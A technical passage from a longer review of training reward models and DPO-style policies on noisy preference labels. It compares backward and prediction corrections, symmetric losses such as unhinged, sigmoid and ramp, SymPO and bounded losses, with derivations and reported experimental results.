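When s is above 1 − ε, the right-hand side is above 1, so no margin can reach it and the loss keeps falling as the margin widens. With a single label, s is 1 and this always happens unless the network ties the pair to others like it. Extra labels reduce the problem but don't remove it. If every pair has a certain winner and ten labels, and ε = 0.2, then nine or ten of the labels will be correct in about 38 percent of pairs, and those pairs still have no finite best margin.

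Plain DPO also widens the margin of a pair whose labels all agree, but the slope of its loss shrinks as the margin grows, to 0.05 at a margin of 3. The slope of the corrected loss never drops below ε/(1 − 2ε). In DPO the margin contains the term −β log π(b), where b is the recorded loser, so a policy can widen the margin indefinitely by making the loser less and less probable, without writing better responses.

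The theorems avoid the problem by assuming that certain quantities are bounded. Natarajan and colleagues state their lemma for bounded losses, but the logistic loss is unbounded. Their bounds for linear classifiers also assume that the weights are limited in size. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues assume that scores and parameters stay within fixed limits when they bound rDPO's error. A large network trained for many epochs may not satisfy these conditions, or may satisfy them only with limits too large to be useful.

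### Restoring a lower limit

Researchers first studied this failure in positive-unlabeled learning, where a classifier has some positive examples and many unlabeled ones. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (Kiryo, Niu and colleagues, 2017) describes an unbiased risk estimator for this setting. To estimate the loss on negative examples, we calculate the loss of calling every unlabeled example negative and subtract the part that comes from hidden positives. The true difference cannot be below zero, but a flexible network can make the estimate negative.

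They demonstrated this on handwritten digits, separating even from odd with 100 positive and 59,900 unlabeled examples. The unbiased training risk went negative, and on test data the unbiased method started out better than ordinary training on 150 labeled digits but ended up worse. Their remedy replaces the estimated difference with zero whenever it is negative. In practice, when the difference in a batch falls below a set tolerance, the algorithm takes a smaller step in the opposite direction to undo some of the overfitting. The network trained this way had the lowest test risk at the end. *Risk-Consistent Multiclass Learning from Random Label-Subset Membership Queries* (2026) also finds negative risks in another weak-label setting and traces them to the same kind of subtraction.

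Han, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Pumpout*, applied the idea to noisy labels. One variant, simple clipping, ignores any training example whose corrected loss is negative. The other, Pumpout, reverses the gradient on such examples and scales it down by a factor chosen on a validation set. They tested both on images and news articles with up to 50 percent of labels wrong. In the hardest setting on handwritten digits, both stopped test accuracy from declining, and Pumpout ended with higher accuracy than clipping. On CIFAR-10 with 50 percent random flips, Pumpout performed about as well as the other methods. A later version of the paper, *SIGUA* (2018), explains the rule by treating a strongly negative loss as a sign that the network has memorized the example.

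Applying the limit to each preference pair separately would be a mistake. At ε = 0.2, the corrected logistic loss of a correct record turns negative at a margin of 0.97, where the model gives the winner only a 72 percent chance, too low to suggest memorization. If training ignores correct records above this margin while flipped records still pull the margin down, the margin on a clear pair stops near 0.97, whereas uncorrected DPO would have reached 1.39. At ε = 0.4, the corresponding margins are 0.28 and 0.41. Test accuracy would not show this damage, because the model can still rank the responses in each pair correctly.

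Applying the limit to the batch average, as Kiryo and colleagues do, fits the theory better, since that average estimates a clean risk that cannot be negative. The limit needs a tolerance, however, because the average can be negative by chance. Suppose the model correctly gives every clear pair a margin of 3, with ε = 0.2. The corrected loss of one record has a standard deviation of 2, so the average over 64 pairs has a standard deviation of 0.25, while the clean loss is only 0.05. About four batches in ten would have a negative average, and without a tolerance training would keep undoing correct progress.

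Zero is also a loose lower limit on the corrected loss when many comparisons are close. *Label Noise* (2023) argues that even a model that knows exactly how the labels arose has a loss above zero on noisy data, so a training loss below that level suggests overfitting. The same reasoning applies to the corrected loss because clean preferences are themselves random. If a third of the pairs have p = 0.95, a third 0.8 and a third 0.6, the best possible clean risk is 0.46. A training average of 0.2 would already suggest overfitting, but a limit at zero would not detect it.

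*ESA* (2024) lists another fix, taken from positive-unlabeled learning, that replaces every −ℓ(z) in the risk with ℓ(−z). For preference pairs, this would turn the term −εℓ(−z) into εℓ(z), making the whole loss ℓ(z)/(1 − 2ε). That is the plain loss with a larger learning rate, so the fix would remove the correction along with the instability.

### When the assumed rate is wrong

*Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls the need to know the flip rates the bottleneck for methods of this kind. The formula for the best margin shows what a wrong rate does. With unlimited labels, the share s becomes the recorded probability q, and a developer who assumes ε̂ obtains

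σ(z) = (q − ε̂) / (1 − 2ε̂).

The example pair has p = 0.8 and a true flip rate of 0.2, so q is 0.68. The last column shows how often a policy would choose a over b if β = 0.5 and the reference policy gave them equal probability.

| Assumed ε̂ | Fitted probability | Log-odds | Policy chooses a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 82% |
| 0.1 | 0.725 | 0.97 | 87% |
| 0.2 (true rate) | 0.80 | 1.39 | 94% |
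| 0.25 | 0.86 | 1.82 | 97% |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 2.94 | 99.7% |
| 0.35 | above 1 | no limit | 100% |

For a pair with a clean preference probability of 0.8 and a true flip rate of ε = 0.2, an estimate ε̂ that is 0.1 too low reduces the fitted log-odds by 0.42, and one that is 0.1 too high raises them by 1.56. The error is larger for clearer pairs. With ε̂ = 0.3, every pair with a clean probability above 0.83 has no finite best margin, so its margin grows without bound, as it does under memorization. Collecting more labels doesn't fix this.

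This is a problem because repeated labels and joint fitting can both overestimate ε. In the earlier example with clean probabilities of 0.95, 0.8 and 0.6 and no flips, the agreement formula gave a rate of 18 percent. A developer who used that rate would turn the 0.8 into 0.97 and the 0.6 into 0.66, and the fitted margin on the 0.95 pairs would grow without limit. It is safer to assume a rate somewhat below the estimate, since ε̂ = 0 just gives ordinary DPO.

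Natarajan and colleagues tested wrong rates directly and found little harm. On six small public datasets with true rates of 0, 0.2 and 0.4, they misstated the rates by up to 0.4 and compared accuracy with that of the correctly specified method. Most of the ratios were close to 1. This is what we would expect from a measure that ignores scale, because

σ(z) − ½ = (p − ½)(1 − 2ε)/(1 − 2ε̂),

which has the right sign as long as both rates are below one half. The result says nothing about whether the fitted probabilities were right, and a preference-trained policy depends on those. Order can suffer as well when a reward model has to fit many pairs with one number per response, since log-odds corrected at the wrong rate do not add up.

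Knowing the correct flip rate does not make up for having too little data. In the main comparison by Natarajan and colleagues, the corrected logistic loss reached 98.5 percent accuracy on a simple two-dimensional problem with 40 percent flips. At the same flip rate on the public datasets, which have between 215 and about 2,100 examples, four of the six corrected classifiers scored within three percentage points of the accuracy of always guessing the larger class.

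### What rDPO achieved

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues ran their controlled test on IMDb movie reviews. Given the first 20 tokens of a review, gpt2-large, already fine-tuned on such reviews, generated four continuations, which gave six pairs per prompt. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward, with higher scores for more positive text. They kept only pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1, which left 10,000 pairs for training and 2,000 for evaluation, and then flipped 40 percent of the labels at random. Each method trained for 1,000 steps with 16 pairs per step.

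| Method | Mean reward, 200 steps | 400 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| rDPO | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| SLiC | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| DPO | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| cDPO | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

DPO's final standard deviation was 0.32, about what we would see if 12 percent of its reviews failed, scoring near 0, and the rest scored near 1. rDPO's was 0.00, which suggests that practically none of its reviews failed. Smoothing did worse than no correction, as the theory predicts.

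The experiment's design favors rDPO in several ways. The flips are random with a single rate, and the filter removes the most closely matched pairs. Training covers the dataset only 1.6 times, which leaves little time for the memorization that makes the corrected loss diverge. A policy also cannot be too positive for the classifier, so the experiment would hardly penalize margins that are too large. Because 40 percent flips limit DPO's margins to 0.41, a smaller β might have helped DPO close part of the gap.

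With a separate reward model, the correction recovered most of the reward lost to flipped labels. PPO reached a mean reward of 0.99 when the reward model trained on clean labels and 0.78 when it trained on flipped ones. The corrected rPPO reached 0.94. Smoothing reached 0.87, beating the plain loss here although it had done worse than the plain loss with DPO. It may have helped by restraining a reward model that had become overconfident about wrong labels, a benefit that the analysis with unlimited data leaves out.

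The second test used HH-RLHF, whose flip rate is unknown, and added no flips. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained rDPO with ε̂ from 0.1 to 0.4, chose 0.1 because it gave the best accuracy on part of the test set, and used the same value for cDPO. A judge model then compared each policy's responses with the dataset's chosen responses. The table shows each method's percentage improvement in win rate over the model before preference training.

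| Method | gpt2-large | Llama-2-7b |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 22.20 | 45.78 |
| cDPO | 18.34 | 39.16 |
| rDPO | 24.32 | 51.20 |

rDPO gains 2.1 points over DPO with gpt2-large and 5.4 with Llama-2-7b. Llama-2-13b-chat judged the gpt2-large outputs and GPT-4 judged the Llama-2-7b outputs, so the larger gain may not come from the size of the policy. The results are single figures without error bars, and rDPO had one more setting tuned on test data than DPO did. The best value for that setting, 0.1, is weak evidence about the flip rate of HH-RLHF, since it may compensate for a β that was too high.

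## Symmetric losses, which need no flip rate

The corrected loss depends on an estimate of the flip rate, and an estimate that is too high drives the rewards to extremes. Symmetric losses don't need this estimate. A loss is symmetric if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) equals a constant K at every margin z. Random flips then scale and shift every model's risk by the same amounts, so the best model on clean labels is also the best on recorded labels. However, symmetric losses don't recover the size of the rewards.

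### Why the flips cancel

Suppose a model gives a pair a margin of z in favor of the clean winner. If the label flips, the recorded margin is −z and the loss is ℓ(−z) = K − ℓ(z). Averaging over flips and pairs gives

R̃ = (1 − ε)R + ε(K − R) = (1 − 2ε)R + εK.

For ε below one half, the factor 1 − 2ε is positive, so the clean risk R and the recorded risk R̃ rank models in the same order. For example, if K = 1 and two models have clean risks of 0.10 and 0.30, their recorded risks at ε = 0.4 are 0.42 and 0.46. The gap shrinks to a fifth of its size, but the order is the same. The proof assumes one flip rate for all pairs, and a fixed display order could violate that assumption.

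The logistic loss has no such constant. For any loss,

R̃ = (1 − 2ε)R + ε · E[ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z)],

and for the logistic loss the sum in brackets is 1.39 at z = 0 and 3.10 at z = 3 or −3. Flips therefore add a penalty on every large margin, whether the model is right or wrong. This penalty is what caps the margin on a clear pair at 1.39 when ε = 0.2.

Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2014), in *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise*, proved the theorem for ordinary classifiers, generalizing an earlier result about the 0–1 loss, which is symmetric with K = 1. Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, proved a converse. If a loss and its backward-corrected version rank all models alike, at every flip rate and on every dataset, the loss must be symmetric. The link to the correction is easy to see. Putting ℓ(−z) = K − ℓ(z) into the formula for the corrected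 loss gives

ℓ̃(z) = (ℓ(z) − εK) / (1 − 2ε),

which is the original loss, rescaled and shifted. Correcting a symmetric loss does nothing, so there is no reason to know ε. Weaker kinds of robustness don't require symmetry. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* describes a wider class, the "asymmetric" losses, that also tolerates noise when clean labels dominate.

*On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019) proves a version for differences between two scores, the form that reward models use, but it assumes a different kind of noise. Suppose an unreliable checker sorts answers into an accepted pile and a rejected pile, and a developer builds each pair by taking one answer from each pile. If 90 percent of the accepted answers and 20 percent of the rejected ones are right, then 72 percent of the pairs have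 the right answer marked as better, 2 percent have it marked as worse, and 26 percent contain two right or two wrong answers. In that last group, each answer is equally likely to have come from either pile, so the average loss is K/2 whatever the model does. The recorded risk is 0.7R + 0.15K, so again the ranking of models does not change. Under the logistic loss, the same 26 percent would push the scores of equally good answers together.

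### How flips defeat convex losses

With unlimited data and a model that can give every pair any score, the logistic loss also keeps the right order under random flips. The case for symmetric losses is stronger when the model is limited. In *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, Long and Servedio (2010) showed that for any nonzero flip rate, there are four examples on which a limited model trained with a convex loss like the logistic does no better than guessing.

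Their construction carries over directly to preference pairs. The reward is a weighted sum of two features, and each pair is represented by the better response's features minus the worse one's. All clean labels are certain, and the four pairs are equally common. The table uses one instance, with a logistic loss and ε = 0.2.

| Pairs | Feature difference | Margin with weights (1, 0) | Margin after logistic fit to flipped labels |
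|---|---|---|---|
| One | (1, 0) | 1 | 1.64 |
| One | (0.05, 0.25) | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Two | (0.05, −0.05) | 0.05 | −0.05 |

Weights of (1, 0) put all four pairs in the right order, and so would the weights that minimize the logistic loss on clean labels. With 20 percent flips, the minimum is instead at (1.64, 2.60), which gets half of the pairs wrong. The average slope of the loss on a clear pair with margin m is σ(m) − 0.8, so the derivative in the second weight at this point is 0.25 · (0.675 − 0.8) − 2 · 0.05 · (0.488 − 0.8), which is zero. The derivative in the first weight is also zero, and the risk is convex, so no other weights give a lower risk.

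The cause is the cap on margins, since each pair's loss is lowest at a margin of 1.39. With weights of (1.39, 0), the first pair is already there, while the other three have margins of only 0.07. Raising the first weight would increase those three margins slowly, and it would raise the first pair's loss because some of that pair's labels are flipped. Raising the second weight reduces the total loss more. It moves the second pair up five times as fast as it moves each of the last two down, so the fitted model ranks those two wrongly in order to bring the second pair closer to 1.39.

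Long and Servedio prove that an example of this form exists for every flip rate between 0 and one half and every convex, smooth, decreasing loss that approaches zero for large margins, such as the logistic and exponential losses. Neither stopping early nor limiting the total size of the weights helps. The theorem doesn't cover the squared loss, because that loss rises again beyond a margin of 1. But on the four pairs above, the squared loss puts the last two in the wrong order even when every label is clean.

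How much this matters for preference training depends on the model. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, attribute the failure to the linear model class rather than the losses. A large network is far from linear when all its parameters are trained. But a reward model is linear when only its last layer is trained on frozen features, and even the most flexible reward model can score a pair only by the difference between two rewards. The theorem for symmetric losses covers both cases because it assumes nothing about the model class.

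### The unhinged loss and its price

If a loss is symmetric, then ℓ(z) = K − ℓ(−z). When ℓ is convex, the right-hand side is concave, so ℓ is both convex and concave, and only straight lines are both. Up to scale and shift, the one useful convex symmetric loss is therefore

ℓ(z) = 1 − z,

which van Rooyen and colleagues call the unhinged loss, since it is the hinge loss without the floor at zero. It escapes Long and Servedio's theorem because it keeps falling below zero as the margin grows. A very wrong pair costs a lot, but a very right pair earns just as much.

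For a linear reward, minimizing the unhinged loss with a limit on the length of the weight vector gives weights proportional to the average feature difference between recorded winners and losers. Random flips only shorten that average. For the four pairs, the average is (0.29, 0.04), and using it as the weight vector orders all four correctly. Van Rooyen and colleagues ran 125 trials on a version of this problem, each with 800 training examples. The hinge loss misclassified 15 percent of test examples at ε = 0.1 and 42 percent at ε = 0.4, while the unhinged loss misclassified none at either rate.

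The unhinged loss is robust because a pair's influence on the weights doesn't depend on its current margin. *The perils of being unhinged* (Long and Servedio, 2021) uses a second construction to show that this same property can make the loss fail. One pair has the feature difference (1, 0), another has (0.05, 0.999), and two have (0.05, −0.1). Weights of (1, 0) again order every pair correctly. But the average difference, (0.288, 0.200), gives the last two pairs a margin of −0.006 when used as the weights, so the unhinged loss gets half the pairs wrong even with clean labels. Flips don't make it any worse. Robustness in this sense means only that a method does as well with flips as without them.

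Results on real data are usually better. Charoenphakdee and colleagues trained small networks on a positive set and a negative set of examples, with 35 percent of the positive set and 45 percent of the negative set mislabeled. On the twonorm dataset, the unhinged loss reached a balanced accuracy of 96.7 percent and the sigmoid loss 95.4, against 80.2 for the logistic loss. With convolutional networks on images, the unhinged loss did poorly in most of the comparisons, which they suspect is because it has no lower bound. Their alternative, the barrier hinge loss, equals the unhinged loss within a chosen range of margins and rises steeply outside it. It is therefore convex and never negative, but symmetric only inside that range. It scored 96.2 percent on twonorm and did better than the unhinged loss with the image networks.

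In DPO the missing floor lets margins grow without limit, as it does for the corrected loss.

### Where the corrected loss ends up

The unhinged loss is also the limit of rDPO under heavy noise. The corrected logistic loss is ½[ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z)] − z/(2(1 − 2ε)). Multiplying by 2(1 − 2ε), which doesn't change the minimizer, gives

(1 − 2ε)[ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z)] − z.

As ε approaches one half, the first term vanishes and leaves −z, the unhinged loss minus 1. The size of the rescaled slope lies between 2ε and 2 − 2ε at every margin, which is 0.2 to 1.8 for ε = 0.1 and 0.8 to 1.2 for ε = 0.4. Setting rDPO's flip rate to 0.4 therefore makes the loss nearly linear. Only the remaining curved term, with a weight of 0.2, keeps the margins finite.

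Plain DPO starts with small margins, where its logistic loss is also nearly linear, at about log 2 − z/2. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that, under strong enough regularization, the solution for any smooth loss of the kind Long and Servedio study points in the same direction as the unhinged loss's solution. A DPO run that stops while its margins are small probably gets some of this robustness. That would fit the one-epoch results on UltraFeedback, where flipping 30 percent of the labels left the accuracy of the ordering intact.

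### Sigmoid and ramp

A symmetric loss with a floor cannot be convex. The two common choices are smooth or piecewise-linear versions of the 0–1 loss:

| Loss | Formula | Slope | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^z) | −σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) | 1 |
| Ramp | ½ − z/2, held between 0 and 1 | −½ for margins between −1 and 1, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| Unhinged | 1 − z | −1 | 2 |

The next table gives each loss at several margins, with the size of its slope in parentheses. The last column gives the slope of the logistic loss for comparison.

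| Margin | Sigmoid | Ramp | Unhinged | Logistic slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.993 (0.007) | 1 (0) | 6 (1) | 0.993 |
| −2 | 0.881 (0.105) | 1 (0) | 3 (1) | 0.881 |
| −0.5 | 0.622 (0.235) | 0.75 (0.5) | 1.5 (1) | 0.622 |
| 0 | 0.5 (0.25) | 0.5 (0.5) | 1 (1) | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.378 (0.235) | 0.25 (0.5) | 0.5 (1) | 0.378 |
| 2 | 0.119 (0.105) | 0 (0) | −1 (1) | 0.119 |
| 5 | 0.007 (0.007) | 0 (0) | −4 (1) | 0.007 |

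Differentiating ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) = K shows that a symmetric loss has the same slope at z and −z. So on any pair, a correct label and a flipped one produce gradients of equal size and opposite sign, and the net gradient follows the majority label.

The theorem also implies that, with unlimited data and plain gradient descent, training on flipped labels passes through the same models as training on clean labels, only more slowly. This is because R̃ equals (1 − 2ε)R plus a constant, so its gradient is 1 − 2ε times the clean gradient at every parameter setting. At ε = 0.4, training takes five times as long.

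### SymPO

Nishimori and colleagues put a symmetric loss into DPO and call the method Symmetric Preference Optimization, or SymPO. The objective is

E[ℓ(c̃ · (β log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) − β log(π(b)/π_ref(b))))],

with the sigmoid or ramp loss as ℓ. It is DPO with one function replaced, and it has no flip rate to set.

Nishimori and colleagues guarantee policy improvement, which follows from rank preservation as described in the section on random flips. The two most demanding conditions are that every possible pair of responses has some chance of appearing in the data and that training minimizes the exact risk. They acknowledge that the guarantee is asymptotic and does not fully extend to finite samples.

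Full coverage is hard to achieve in a dataset with two responses per prompt. Suppose four responses have true rewards 4, 3, 2 and 1, and annotators compare only the first with the second and the third with the fourth. Learned rewards of 5, 0, 10 and 5 order both compared pairs correctly with a margin of 5. With β = 1 and a reference policy that treats all four alike, the trained policy gives the third response 99 percent of the time, and the average true reward falls from 2.5 to 2.0. DPO has the same limitation, since no loss can learn from comparisons that nobody made. In practice, people hope the network generalizes across prompts, but the theorem doesn't cover whether it will.

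The digit experiment from the section on random flips also tested losses other than the logistic one, and it is the cleanest test of the loss itself. The table shows the share of 1,000 test pairs in which the reward model picked the larger digit, averaged over five runs.

| Loss | No flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 89.8 | 73.9 | 58.3 |
| Hinge | 89.4 | 74.5 | 57.6 |
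| Unhinged | 77.7 | 74.0 | 61.6 |
| Ramp | 92.2 | 86.8 | 70.8 |
| Sigmoid | 91.2 | 85.6 | 68.8 |

The ramp and sigmoid losses beat the logistic loss by more than ten points at 40 percent flips, with standard deviations below two points. They also seem to do slightly better with no flips, perhaps because even the "clean" labels are noisy. These labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with the digit as the reward, so a 3 loses to a 2 about 27 percent of the time. Over all pairs of different digits, about 8.6 percent of clean labels favor the smaller digit, and the network can memorize those too.

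The theorem that flips don't change the best model applies to exact averages, so it doesn't rule out the ramp loss's fall from 92.2 to 70.8. At ε = 0.4, the difference in risk between a good model and a bad one is a fifth as large as it is without flips, but the randomness of 10,000 labels doesn't shrink in proportion.

The unhinged loss reached only 77.7 percent accuracy, even on clean labels. The network's output was clipped to between −20 and 20. Since the unhinged loss is linear, the risk is 1 minus a sum over responses, in which each reward is multiplied by how much more often that response wins than loses. The risk is therefore lowest when every response that wins more than it loses gets a reward of 20 and every other response gets −20. Digits 5 to 9 all get 20 and digits 0 to 4 all get −20, so the model can't rank digits within either group. Five ninths of random pairs of different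 digits have one from each group. The model gets those right and guesses the others, for an expected accuracy of 5/9 + ½ · 4/9, or 77.8 percent.

Since the unhinged loss is classification-calibrated, this is a second counterexample to the claim that minimizing any such loss preserves the ranking of responses.

In language model experiments with injected flips, the sigmoid version beat DPO by a few points of win rate. In the abstract of the 2026 version, Nishimori and colleagues claim "competitive or higher performance" compared with other robust methods in high noise.

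### Rewards without a scale

Under the sigmoid loss, a pair whose first response wins with probability p has an average loss of

p(1 − σ(z)) + (1 − p)σ(z) = p − (2p − 1)σ(z).

If p is above one half, this falls as z grows and never reaches a minimum, even on clean labels. The logistic loss has its minimum at the log-odds, as *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) also derives for DPO. Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove that for any calibrated symmetric loss, the best score depends only on whether p is above or below one half, so it does not determine p. For the ramp loss, every margin from 1 upward is equally good.

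A preference-trained policy depends on those magnitudes. On clean labels with p = 0.55 and β = 0.5, DPO's optimum multiplies the reference policy's odds of the better response by only 1.5, while SymPO's optimum gives the other response zero probability. In DPO, β sets how far the optimal policy is from the reference. SymPO has no finite optimum, so β only sets how steep the loss is, and the distance depends on when training stops. Nishimori and colleagues trained for about 625 steps (one epoch of 20,000 pairs in batches of 32).

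Stopping early keeps some information about magnitude, because the margins of close pairs change more slowly. Under gradient descent on a single pair's margin with a learning rate of 1, the margin after t steps is roughly the z that solves 2z + e^z − e^(−z) = (2p − 1)t.

| Clean probability | True log-odds | Margin after 20 steps | Margin after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 3.5 |
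| 0.9 | 2.20 | 2.4 | 5.0 |

The true log-odds differ by a factor of 5.4. After 20 steps the margins differ by a factor of 2.6, and after 200 steps by 1.4. Flips slow this process, so a run of fixed length also stops closer to the reference policy when the data is noisier. A developer who wants the same policy from noisier labels has to train longer, and needs the flip rate to calculate how much longer.

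A separate reward model has the same defect. If it was trained with the sigmoid loss, its scores rank responses but the gaps between them mean little, and reinforcement learning then uses those gaps as if they were meaningful. The scores need some other limit in place of the missing optimum, such as a bound or a penalty on their size, tuned on the quality of the final responses.

The flat ends of the sigmoid and ramp losses protect a well-trained model from flipped labels, which look like confident errors and so have almost no gradient. But real confident errors also have almost no gradient. Suppose a model gives a clear pair a margin of −5 and every label on the pair is correct. By the same single-pair approximation, the logistic loss brings the margin back to zero in about 6 steps and the sigmoid loss in about 158. The ramp loss never does, unless other pairs move the parameters.

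DPO-style training starts with every margin at zero, so no pair begins on a flat part of the curve, but pairs can reach one quickly. With β = 0.1, as in SymPO's language-model runs, the ramp loss becomes flat once the log-ratios of the two responses differ by 10. Two 200-token responses reach that difference if their log-ratios shift in opposite directions by an average of 0.025 per token.

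## Bounded losses, with and without an assumed flip rate

The logistic loss preserves the size of rewards, but a single wrong label can strongly affect the model. Symmetric losses are less sensitive to wrong labels but don't preserve the size of rewards. Bounded losses lie between the two. A bounded loss cannot exceed a fixed value however negative the margin becomes, so its slope must approach zero as the margin falls. At a margin of −10, the logistic loss still has a slope of almost 1 in magnitude on a flipped label, while a bounded loss has a slope close to zero.

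A cap gives a weaker guarantee than symmetry. The recorded risk, derived in the section on symmetric losses, is

R̃ = (1 − 2ε)R + ε · E[ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z)].

Symmetry makes the last term constant. With a bounded loss, the sum ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) can vary, but only between a lowest value S₁ and a highest value S₂. Let f̂ be the model with the lowest recorded risk and f* the one with the lowest clean risk. Then

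(1 − 2ε)R(f̂) + εS₁ ≤ R̃(f̂) ≤ R̃(f*) ≤ (1 − 2ε)R(f*) + εS₂,

and therefore

R(f̂) − R(f*) ≤ ε(S₂ − S₁) / (1 − 2ε).

Flipped labels can make the trained model worse, but only by a bounded amount. The argument works for any class of models, including reward models too limited to fit every pair. It fails for the logistic loss because S₂ is infinite.

### Correcting the prediction instead of the loss

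The backward correction reweights the loss. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* also describes a forward, or prediction, correction, which keeps the same loss function but changes the probability it is applied to. The model assigns probability σ(z) to the recorded winner being the clean winner. If labels flip at an assumed rate ε̂, the probability of the recorded label is ε̂ + (1 − 2ε̂)σ(z), and the corrected loss is the negative logarithm of that probability.

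Preference learning has used this loss since at least 2017, when Christiano and colleagues built a constant flip rate into their reward model. Their constant flip rate is equivalent to prediction correction with ε̂ = 0.05.

To simplify the formula, write a = ε̂/(1 − ε̂) and substitute σ(z) = e^z/(e^z + 1):

ε̂ + (1 − 2ε̂)σ(z) = (1 − ε̂)(e^z + a)/(e^z + 1).

Since 1 − ε̂ = 1/(1 + a), the loss is

−log[(e^z + a)/(e^z + 1)] + log(1 + a).

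The second term doesn't depend on the model, so we can drop it. This leaves the loss that Wang and colleagues propose. They derive it differently, by writing the log-odds of flipped labels as a function of the clean log-odds and substituting the result into the logistic loss. They call it the Unbiased Reward Model (URM) loss when z is a difference between two rewards, and Unbiased Direct Preference Optimization (UDPO) when z is DPO's margin. "Unbiased" is slightly misleading, because this loss uses prediction correction, which only has the same minimizer as the clean loss. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* calls this a weaker property than that of the backward-corrected loss, whose average over flips equals the clean loss for every model.

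At very negative margins, the fraction inside the logarithm approaches a, so the loss cannot exceed log(1/a). The size of its slope is

(1 − a)e^z / [(e^z + a)(e^z + 1)],

which peaks at z = ½ log a with a value of (1 − √a)/(1 + √a).

| Assumed rate ε̂ | Highest loss | Margin with the steepest slope | Steepest slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.94 | −1.47 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 2.20 | −1.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 1.39 | −0.69 | 0.33 |
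| 0.4 | 0.41 | −0.20 | 0.10 |

By Bayes' rule, the slope equals the probability that the recorded winner is better after seeing the label, minus the model's probability before seeing it. Suppose the model gives the recorded winner a 5 percent chance of being better and ε̂ = 0.2. After seeing the label, the chance is 0.8 · 0.05/(0.8 · 0.05 + 0.2 · 0.95) = 17 percent, so the slope is 0.17 − 0.05 = 0.12. The logistic loss treats the label as certain, so its slope is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95.

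As ε̂ approaches one half, a approaches 1 and the loss becomes (1 − a)/(1 + e^z), which is the sigmoid loss times a small constant. Raising the assumed rate therefore moves prediction correction from the logistic loss toward the sigmoid loss, whereas it moves backward correction toward the unhinged loss. The small constant slows training. Wang and colleagues offer a normalized version that divides the loss by its steepest slope, which multiplies it by 3 at ε̂ = 0.2 and by about 10 at ε̂ = 0.4.

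### The same target with different weights

With unlimited data, the prediction-corrected loss on a pair is lowest where the predicted probability of the recorded label matches its actual frequency q, so

σ(z) = (q − ε̂)/(1 − 2ε̂).

This is the target of the backward correction too. The two are even more closely related than that. Write f(z) for ε̂ + (1 − 2ε̂)σ(z). At every margin, the slope of the prediction-corrected loss equals the slope of the backward-corrected loss times

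(1 − 2ε̂)² σ(z)σ(−z) / [f(z)f(−z)].

This factor is the same at z and −z, so it depends on how confident the model is about the pair, not on which response the label favors. At ε̂ = 0.2, it is 0.36 at a margin of 0, 0.31 at 1, 0.09 at 3 and 0.015 at 5. Prediction correction is therefore the backward correction with less weight on pairs the model is confident about.

If a reward model can represent the clean probabilities, the weights don't matter, because the model can match every pair's target at the same time. In the earlier example with four responses, where plain DPO ranked b above a, the true rewards minimize both corrected losses. If the model can't represent the clean probabilities, the weights determine which pairs it fits badly. Minimizing the backward-corrected loss then gives the reward function with the lowest clean risk, while minimizing the prediction-corrected loss may give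 a different one.

Capping the loss helps with some limited models. On the four pairs based on Long and Servedio's construction, the logistic loss put two pairs in the wrong order because it kept the clearest pair's margin at 1.39. With prediction correction and the correct flip rate, the average loss on each pair keeps falling as its margin grows. Weights of (w, 0) order all four pairs correctly, and increasing w brings every pair closer to its lowest loss. But the corrected loss isn't convex, so gradient descent may not find these weights.

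The two corrections differ more clearly on finite data. Suppose every pair has a certain winner and one label, and ε = ε̂ = 0.2. Under the backward correction, the loss of a model that memorizes the labels has no lower limit. Under prediction correction, memorizing the labels lowers the average loss by 0.2 · log 4 = 0.28 per pair relative to following the clean rule with wide margins, compared with 0.50 under the plain logistic loss.

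Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, point out that if a network can fit every training label, prediction correction has the same minimizer as ordinary cross-entropy, even when the flip rates are exactly right. Any benefit then has to come during training, before the network reaches that minimizer. At a margin of 3 in favor of the clean winner, the loss on a flipped label has a slope of 0.12 with prediction correction, compared with 0.95 for ordinary cross-entropy, so the network takes longer to memorize the label and early stopping is more likely to prevent it.

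Having several labels per pair helps, but not always. Liu (2021), in *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise*, shows that backward correction is equivalent to training on a corrected share of labels, (s − ε)/(1 − 2ε), clipped to between 0 and 1, where s is the observed share. With three labels and ε = 0.2, an observed share of 2/3 for the better response becomes 0.78. But in about 10 percent of pairs only one of the three labels is right, and the correction lowers the share from 1/3 to 0.22, which is worse than no correction. Liu proves that correcting beats memorizing with probability at least 1 − e^(−2n(½ − ε)²) for n labels, which is at least 83 percent for ten labels at this flip rate. Prediction correction has the same minimizer on each pair, so it also moves the share further in the wrong direction when most of the labels are wrong.

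Liu also points out that the standard proof of unbiasedness assumes that the model's prediction, given the clean label, doesn't depend on whether the recorded label flipped. A model that has memorized the recorded labels violates this assumption, so the corrected average is an unreliable estimate of its clean loss.

*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* reports that prediction correction did better than backward correction in its experiments, and attributes this partly to avoiding explicit matrix inversion, which can be unstable.

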